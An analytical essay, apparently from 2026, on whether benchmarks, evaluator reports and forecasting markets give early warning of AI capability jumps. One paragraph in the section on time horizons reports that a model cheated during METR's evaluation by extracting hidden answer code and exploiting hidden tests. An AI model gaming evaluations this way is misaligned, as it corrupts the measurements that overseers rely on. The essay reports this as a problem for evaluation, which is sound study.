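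### What the public index showed in 2026

Between September 2024 and June 2026, the ECI frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 165.8 when extended to 17 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI reported on that week, scored 166, so it was almost exactly on trend even though it had helped solve famous open problems in mathematics.

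Claude Mythos Preview, the clearest candidate for a jump that year, has no entry in Epoch AI's September data. The record score rose from 158.6 in March, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, to 161.7 in April, set by GPT-5.5 Pro. Both scores were within two points of the trend line, so someone watching only the public index that spring would have seen nothing unusual.

Progress may have sped up after October 2025. A straight line fitted to the seven record-setting models up to that month rises by 12.7 points a year, and one fitted to the next six rises by 17.4. The ratio is about 1.4, far below a twofold threshold, and the difference is only about twice its standard error. That calculation also ignores the uncertainty in each model's score, typically two to three points either way.

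Revisions to older scores complicate such comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September and 162 in Lee's comparison two weeks later. A revision of half a point or more is small, but it equals nearly two weeks of progress at the current pace. An analyst testing a warning rule on past data should save the index as it stood on each date, or the test will use information that nobody had at the time.

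### Time horizons and false jumps

METR measures progress with "time horizons". It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm and check whether the line gets steeper.

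Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a jump on this measure. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and ten weeks later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, which Cotra considered much too low by March.

At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, the trend predicted a horizon of almost eight hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for the measured horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was consistent with no jump. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI, two points below the trend, which doesn't support a jump either. Cotra explains that the model had solved nearly all of the test's tasks, few of which were very long. When a model is near the top of a test, one or two extra successes can change its estimated horizon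 by many hours.

Changes to a test can also make progress appear to accelerate. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and changed its testing software. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made past progress look about a quarter faster. The added tasks narrowed the uncertainty, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

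ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because plausible systematic errors in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor raises or lowers all the models' horizons together, so it does not change the slope. The slope could still be distorted if METR used stronger experts on the harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

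A model's time horizon can also jump because some tasks of different lengths are about equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement.

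More recently, cheating has become a problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task and used exploits to learn about the hidden tests for another. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. If a new model cheats more than its predecessors and the evaluators miss it, the chart will show a jump that is at least partly false. Discovering the cheating would still matter to anyone worried about the model's behaviour.

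Evaluators have since tried harder and messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

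Critics doubt that the benchmark trend describes ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The slower growth matters more for early warning than the gap in level, because it suggests that a steepening benchmark trend could be a poor guide to how fast real research is changing.

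METR's chart can also lag behind model releases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that because METR has limited staff, it may publish a measurement some time after a release or skip the model entirely.

### The slope inside Anthropic

Anthropic can run the same kind of analysis on models that nobody outside the company has seen. An early example was the system card for Mythos Preview, which gave an estimated speed-up of 1.86 to 4.3 times. The company continued to track the slope through 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports estimates of 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model.

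These later estimates help settle one early doubt about Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had simply used more computing power on one large model, the pace of progress should have fallen back afterwards. Instead, it stayed well above the old rate for at least six months, though closer to the bottom of the original range than the top.

Adding unreleased models raised the estimate again, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that Mythos was a single step up in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models made that claim much harder to defend, but outside forecasters don't have data on them.

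In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal measurements and staff. METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's contribution to research. The comparison period starts about when Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up, so this would be a second doubling of the rate. The two estimates use different indices, so multiplying them gives only a rough figure.

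METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Still, the conclusion changed the views of some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

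A company could use such a slope as a formal trigger. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A company faces the same statistical problems as outsiders, but it has more models to plot and does not have to wait for their release.

### A score that leapt

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real online freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

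On a chart of percentages, Fable 5.2's lead over those two models makes up more than half of the whole year's rise. The sigmoid in Ho and colleagues' model gives a more modest reading. Reversing it turns a score s into ln(s/(1 − s)), which rises in proportion to capability:

| Score | ln(s/(1 − s)) | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −3.66 | |
| 21% | −1.32 | 2.34 |
| 41.3% | −0.35 | 0.97 |

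The total rise is 3.31 in a little over a year, or about 0.26 a month. At that average pace, Fable 5.2's lead of 0.97 equals just under four months of progress, compared with more than six months on the raw percentages. This is still a large lead for one model. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which may explain part of the lead, since models tend to do better when they use more computing power on a task.

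The 41.3% score became public on the day of the model's release, so it gave no warning. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and by 23 September, long before the release, had judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR published that judgement on 9 November, 47 days later. A government with access to such findings would have had more notice than any public benchmark could provide.

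The score could still be an early sign of later effects. Companies take time to reorganise work around a new model, so freelancers and labour ministries may have months to prepare after a release-day result.

### Anonymous models and private tests

Arena, formerly LMArena, rates models using its visitors' votes. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Developers have tested code-named models publicly on Arena and similar sites, and several of these models attracted attention before their release.

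On 29 April 2024, Arena users noticed an unusually strong model called "gpt2-chatbot". Others with similar names followed about a week later. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, one of the company's researchers confirmed that it had been testing a version of the model on Arena. On 3 April 2025, "Quasar Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It turned out to be an early version of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released 11 days later. An image editor called "nano-banana" attracted attention on Arena in mid-August 2025, about two weeks before Google launched it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

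These trials gave 11 to 14 days' notice of a release, but two of the three models were not capability jumps on the ECI. GPT-4o scored 128.8, slightly below the trend for its time. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 when the best model was already at 144.6. Nano-banana was a more useful signal because it launched with a 171-point lead in Arena's ranking of image editors. Users posted about all three within days, so a reporter or analyst who read those posts would have noticed the models sooner than one who relied on published ratings.

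Such trials will probably be less informative about the most powerful models, because a company that thinks a model is too dangerous to release is unlikely to let anonymous visitors use it.

Private testing can also distort the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants can choose to publish only the best result. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. That is enough to change the order when the top models are closely rated, although a real lead of 20 points would mean winning only 53% of votes.

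Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. More data helps a developer learn what Arena's voters ask and which answers they prefer. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test built from similar questions.

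Arena replied that any developer could submit variants and that it was not unfair to one company if another chose to test more. It also rejected the paper's simulations because they treated differences between variants as luck, when some variants really are better. This is a fair objection to the paper's estimate of how large the bias is. But a variant can please Arena's voters more without being more capable, and its higher score would still be a false warning of a capability jump.

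In April 2025 Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, had taken second place on Arena. When Arena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. On the ECI, Maverick scored 133.0, more than 11 points behind the leader. Anyone who took the second-place ranking as evidence of a sudden advance at Meta would have overestimated the model by most of a year's progress. Some prediction-market contracts settle on Arena's rankings, so this kind of distortion can also affect their prices.

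Models can also score too high because they saw test questions, or close copies of them, in training. Researchers at the data company Scale AI checked for this in 2024 by writing more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models at the time barely changed.

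Ho and colleagues looked for similar effects across the industry. They split recent benchmarks into those on which a leading company had published a score and those on which none had, then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies had reported, or about two months of progress at the post-2024 pace. The difference was not statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. However, an average over many models could easily hide one developer's heavy tuning for one test, and a single inflated score is enough to trigger an alarm based on new record scores.

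## Swings in forecasts of when general AI will arrive

The ECI rose fairly steadily from late 2024 to mid-2026, but forecasts of when general AI will arrive did not move steadily. Between February 2025 and late 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus's main question about general AI moved more than three years later and then three years earlier.

### What the Metaculus question asks

The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened on 23 August 2020. It asks when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced such a system, which must be a single program that meets four conditions. According to a copy of the criteria posted under the same title on the forecasting site Manifold, the program must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send text, images and audio. It must also be able to assemble a complicated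 model car when connected to suitable robotic hardware, average at least 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first try.

The series is poor at detecting software advances because the system must also build a model car. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't build the car doesn't count, so a forecaster could be very impressed by it without changing their date. The date also depends on a public announcement, which a company can delay by keeping its best model internal.

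Forecasts on related questions are not very consistent. On the Metaculus page where the median forecast for general AI was 8 November 2030, the median for a "weakly general" system, which has easier criteria, was 3 September 2027. The median forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence, from another question, was 28.1 months. Together these imply superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. Medians do not add exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, but readers of the forum thread *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* had noticed a similar mismatch in 2023. A shift of a few months in any one of these medians probably means little.

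### The series from 2020 to 2026

The table's medians for January 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Other readings come from copies of the question page that Longterm Wiki saved in early 2026, and most of the rest come from Metaculus itself. The last column gives a prominent piece of AI news from before each reading, which may or may not have influenced it.

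| Date of reading | Median | Wait | Earlier news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 years | GPT-3, three months before the question opened |
| Spring 2023 | About 2033 | About 10 years | GPT-4, a few weeks before |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years | OpenAI's o3, 12 days before |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 years | o3, about two months before |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years | GPT-5, 12 weeks before |
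| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years | Claude Opus 4.5, two months before |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 years | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, three weeks before |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years | The same two models, five weeks before |
| About 5 April 2026 | August 2032 | 6.3 years | Leak about Claude Mythos Preview, ten days before |
| Late July to late October 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 to 4.3 years | Announcement of Mythos Preview, at least three months before |

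Most of the large moves followed news that was already public. The start of the long fall in 2022 is a possible exception. In a chart in the 2023 thread, the median drifts later throughout 2021 and then drops steeply. One reader placed the turn in December 2021, several months before Google's language model PaLM and the other spring 2022 results that would best explain it. If that is right, forecasters anticipated the news, but the evidence is weak. Another reader thought the data too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 predicted later dates than any from the end of 2021, and pointed out that researchers had already begun to discuss chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

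The thread also shows why extending a forecast's trend is a mistake. A straight line fitted to the whole series fell by 5.5 years per year, so the predicted arrival date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the data since the start of 2022 fell by 16 years per year, which moved that date to 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without general AI. Three weeks after the later date, the median was June 2033, about where it had been when the thread began. A calibrated forecast has no trend to extend, so the long fall from 2070 to 2031 suggests that the crowd updated too slowly for years, although one series can't prove it.

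### The fire alarm of April 2022

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022. Over the next three days, researchers posted two threads about combining language models with other systems, including robots. By 8 April, a forum user had published *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. The post gave a probability above 30% that AI systems would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. It called for the movement's leaders to switch to advocacy among AI experts to restrict computing power.

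Readers also checked whether forecasters had reacted. One said the Metaculus forecasts had hardly moved, but another replied that the median had gone from 2043 to 2039 in the past week, after almost 18 new predictions on a question with 298. Someone also pointed out that a question with stricter criteria had dates about a decade later, so the 2043 and 2039 medians probably belong to the question on weakly general AI, not the series in the table.

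Even on that question, the median fell after the papers came out, so the drop gave no advance warning of them. Forecasters also gave a 25% chance of arrival before April 2029, close to the post's "more than 30%" over roughly the same period, though the two events differ. The post stood out because its author demanded immediate action.

Most of the criticism was about that demand. One reader who knew several of the movement's leaders offered to argue for any strategy that seemed likely to work, but noted that the post contained no plan. Another feared that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed bans. A third suggested that announcements tend to cluster before the big AI conferences, so a busy week might be weak evidence about the pace of research. Another reader, however, could find no deadline that explained this busy week.

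The author retracted the call on 10 April, calling the post "rash and ill-conceived" and saying it had expressed exasperation at the week's news. The author now thought a fire alarm was unlikely to produce the careful, coordinated effort that the problem needed. The author was also unsure whether an AI built along these lines could improve itself explosively, which was the main reason to raise an alarm. But the author did not change the estimated probability of roughly human-level AI.

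In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) called the claim strongly overstated and offered to bet against the forecast. Two people accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by 1 January 2026, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The milestones included scores above 80% on every task of the knowledge test MMLU, scores above 90% on the competition-style math problems in MATH, and a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

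The concessions are strong evidence that sceptics had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence about general AI. When a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH, Barnett mostly concluded that the test was easier than its reputation suggested, and moved his median forecast for general AI by only a few years. Three years after the bet, the benchmark milestones had been met, but the two about real-world effects had not.

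Later progress supports the post's forecast more clearly than it supports the alarm. The forecast's window of three to seven years from April 2022 runs from April 2025 to April 2029, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had powerful hacking skills, in April 2026. Some readers later concluded that the post had been right and the criticism wrong, and that the movement should have started its public campaign in 2022. They have a point about the lost time. But a government that wanted to act on the post would still have had to work out what to do, and the 30% estimate implied a 70% chance that nothing of the kind would happen by 2029.

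### The reversal of 2025

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 and announced the stronger o3 on 20 December. By February 2025, the median had fallen to 4 April 2030, 15 months earlier than at the start of the year. 80,000 Hours recalls that around that time Sam Altman said OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Dario Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. In April, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

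Then forecasters changed their minds. By 30 October the median was June 2033, and by late January 2026 it was November 2033. 80,000 Hours attributes the reversal mainly to what people learned about reasoning models:

- Companies had trained the models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Many people had hoped that the skill would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't.
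- More than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but the world did not have enough chips to go from one minute to 100 for ordinary use.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, was a very inefficient way to use computing power. A model might reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right.

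The AI Futures Project also moved its dates back by one to two years after correcting an error in its model, which had not allowed for improvements getting harder to find as a field matures. Some of the other arguments later looked weaker. The best-known estimate of how inefficient reinforcement learning is, a factor of a million, relied on limited data about early models. Epoch AI pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so thinking time that is too expensive at first soon becomes affordable.

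The reversal moved the median forecast 28 months later between the start of 2025 and late January 2026, but part of that shift came from time passing without general AI arriving. The expected wait grew from about 6.5 years to 7.8, so only about 1.3 years of the shift came from forecasters changing their views.

The swing looks larger when measured from the February low, when the wait was only 5.1 years, but part of it comes from time passing without general AI arriving. In February, forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 10 October 2026. If they had spread that quarter evenly, about 14% of the total would have fallen before late January 2026. Removing that 14% and scaling up the rest moves the median to about mid-2032, even without any news. The remaining shift of about 16 months was the real change of opinion, and it is close to the first estimate.

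The later end of the forecast range changed most. The date by which forecasters gave a 75% chance of arrival moved from April 2038 in February to June 2045 in October. The date for a 25% chance moved by only two years, to October 2028. Many forecasters evidently still thought general AI could come soon but had become less sure that it would.

### Was the early-2025 fall a false alarm?

The ECI did not justify such a swing in either direction. The index stayed on its faster post-2024 trend, and GPT-5's score in August 2025 was in line with that trend. 80,000 Hours concluded in January 2026 that AI had become a bit more useful every month while the mood around it swung back and forth. On this reading, the early-2025 fall was a false alarm, because forecasters mistook a one-time gain from longer thinking for the start of a much faster trend.

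The fall in the median counts as a false alarm if the limit for a warning is six months, and as a success if it is 18 months. The first reasoning models were already public when the median fell, so the fall could only have warned of a further jump, and none came in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had seen a reasonable case that models would manage eight-hour software tasks, at a 50% success rate, by August of that year. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark the following February. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview the same month, a year after the median's low.

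There is also a good case that the first move was right and the reversal was the mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

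Even the most aggressive forecasts were not wildly wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. 80,000 Hours cites a study of forecasts that relatively optimistic people made at the start of 2025. These forecasters were about right on test scores on average but underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30 billion a year instead of the predicted $16 billion.

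The latest Metaculus data supports the early movers' view. The late-2026 median of November 2030 is only seven months later than the median recorded in February 2025, but three years earlier than the one recorded in January 2026. This doesn't prove the early movers right, since general AI has not arrived and the newest median could be an overreaction too. The optimists were also wrong about how models would improve. Models did get better at acting on their own, but 80,000 Hours credits this to companies training them to do so, rather than to the transfer of skills from mathematics that people had hoped for in early 2025.

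The reversal looks like the worse of the two errors for anyone who used the median as a warning, because the move to 2033 could have led officials to relax at the wrong time. The median was at its latest date since the start of 2025 about a week before Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and less than a month before internal use of Mythos Preview began.

### Back to 2030

The new models came out on the same day in early February 2026, and both companies said their models had helped to build themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had already become popular over the winter holidays. In an update that month, 80,000 Hours wrote that opinion had reversed since its January recording. It warned that opinion was probably overshooting again, and that models might have become useful enough for wide adoption without any change in the underlying pace of progress.

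The Metaculus median shifted more slowly than sentiment did. Three weeks after the releases, it was only seven months earlier than in January. By 15 March it had moved another seven months earlier, to September 2032, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki.

These readings are only a rough test, but they suggest that the forecast gave no clear warning of Mythos Preview and was slow to respond to it. The median fell by seven months between 26 February and 15 March, after internal use had begun but before the leak. The February releases are enough to explain that fall, which is also small for a forecast whose middle half had spanned almost 17 years the previous October. The median moved little after the leak. The next copy on Longterm Wiki, from about ten days after the report in Fortune, shows August 2032, one month earlier than in mid-March.

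At the latest reading, taken some time between late July and late October, the median forecast was 8 November 2030. The forecast wait had nearly halved since January. Forecasters had also become more certain, and the middle half of their distribution now spanned 8.5 years.

The two swings, of 3.6 and 3.0 years, are not clearly too large to be rational. One check is to compare their total squared movement with the fall in the forecasts' variance. If the distributions were roughly bell-shaped, the variance fell by 33, from about 73 in February 2025 to 40 in late 2026, while the squares of the two swings add up to about 22. This is only a rough check, because the distributions are skewed, the figures are medians, and any unrecorded moves between the readings would raise the total. Still, forecasters this uncertain could have reacted sensibly to each piece of news and produced swings that look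 erratic.

### One report, many new dates

The AI Futures Project predicts dates for narrower milestones, which makes its reasons easier to trace than those of 1,900 forecasters on a website. It had moved its forecasts later after *AI 2027*. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the group came to expect autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

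Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) began to reverse this on 2 April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new models and partly because METR had revised its test. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Only some of the move reflected new facts about AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier since April.

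The big shift came less than three months later, on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

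METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration there, which Lifland and colleagues translated into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

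| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

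Several of these methods rely on measurements from Anthropic or on METR's reading of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, more than one row would change. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion.

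In the same weeks, the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, one of several similar changes reported in the news. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) links the new expectations to AI speeding up research, the same development that METR had measured, so Sentinel's shift probably doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's.

METR's report added information because it drew on data from inside Anthropic. It described an acceleration that had begun a year earlier. The updated forecasts turned that pace into dates, which are easier to plan around, but they came after the report and so gave little early warning of the acceleration.

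Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that most of the updates were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal speed for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. The record supports him, since Anthropic published its first estimate of a speed-up in April, seven months before the November update. But he worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

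Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when the report came out but became less comfortable with his position within weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that AI research will speed up. They doubt that faster research will quickly produce systems that beat experts in every other field, because collecting the necessary data outside AI may take years. The report has no evidence on that point, so it gives these people little reason to change their dates. The objection is much stronger against the forecast for AI that beats top experts at everything than against the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration,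 which would weaken both forecasts.

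## Whether probabilities rose before AI milestones that surprised people

General AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say which shifts in its forecast date were right. Narrower questions have resolved, and for a few we can compare the probabilities before and after the news. A dash in the table means there is no dated probability.

| Milestone and first public report | Roughly a week before | Last reading before | After | Lead time |
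|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats a Go professional, January 2016 | – | 30% | 90% | None |
| OpenAI's o3 passes 85% on ARC-AGI, 20 December 2024 | – | About 1% for any given week | Resolved that day | None |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad, 19 July 2025 | 38%, ten days before | 26% or 40%, by different accounts | – | None |

The table includes only events that people remember as surprises and for which an earlier forecast survives. This selection favours misses, because people would probably not remember a milestone as a surprise if it had been forecast at 95% the day before. It also leaves out forecasts that rose without a milestone following, so the table can't be used to estimate precision. Even without the selection problem, zero warnings in three cases would be consistent with recall as high as 71%.

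The table has no dated prices for the two major mathematical results of 2026, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of 8 September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so neither result counts as a hit or a miss.

### AlphaGo and o3

Google's subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. The program's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, a player of middling rank. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a program would beat a professional at 30% before news of the match and 90% afterwards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The remaining doubt was about whether the match was official enough to count.

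DeepMind had played the match in October 2015 and kept the result quiet until January, so people inside the company knew for over three months. Judging by the 30% forecast, little of what they knew had reached forecasters. The late shift was still useful for the next milestone, because forecasters now gave AlphaGo a moderate chance against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and it beat him about six weeks later.

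Models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% when it was allowed to use a great deal of computing power. ARC Prize, which runs the test, described this in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* as a "surprising and important step-function increase".

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) had a median of July 2026 for this milestone and gave a 25% chance of it happening before 27 June 2025. That is about 1% a week if spread evenly over the 27 weeks from o3's announcement to that date. Only four people had forecast, so this is barely an aggregate.

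o3 also solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed about 2%. A survey that happened to be open at the time recorded the reaction. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected benchmark predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Those who answered after the o3 announcement were generally more bullish, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Different people answered before and after, so some of the gap may reflect who responded late.

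### The price that fell before the Olympiad

A gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, required 35 of 42 points, the equivalent of solving five of the six problems perfectly. The play-money site Manifold had a contract on whether an AI would reach that score under the human time limits. Of the three cases, this one has the best price record.

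Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* stood at 77% at the end of January 2025, with 52 traders. The price fell to 51% by 24 May, 44% by 1 July and 38% by 9 July, even as the number of traders grew to 318.

The traders who sold had reasons to expect AI to fail. Leading models had scored below 5% on the US olympiad that spring, because they had learned to produce short answers rather than full proofs. In June, researchers reported that models struggled with subtle reasoning in competitive programming. One trader took a podcast remark by the mathematician Terence Tao to mean that AI would fail, suspected that Tao had inside information, and bet 500 units of Manifold's play money on No.

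Accounts of the last price differ. In the discussion of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, one reader put it at about 40%. A trader remembered odds of 50% a week before the announcement and about 26% at the end. They may have been watching different contracts, but neither mentions a late rise.

That second trader blamed the fall on the lack of news that anyone was trying. Students sat the contest on 15 and 16 July, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes an account saying that the AI companies working with the organisers agreed on the 16th to announce nothing until the 28th. If both accounts are right, traders mistook this agreed silence for failure. The public results were also discouraging. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 11.9% on the problems, and the best public model scored about 31%.

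OpenAI had not joined the agreement. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei posted the company's gold-level score on X on 19 July. Google announced the same score two days later. Insiders therefore had at most about three days to trade on a result before it was public.

Insiders also had little to trade on before the contest, and those who expected failure had no reason to buy. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the techniques were new and that the result surprised many of the company's researchers. In Wei's first week at OpenAI, someone asked him when a model would win gold. He said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had thought 2025 was really unlikely.

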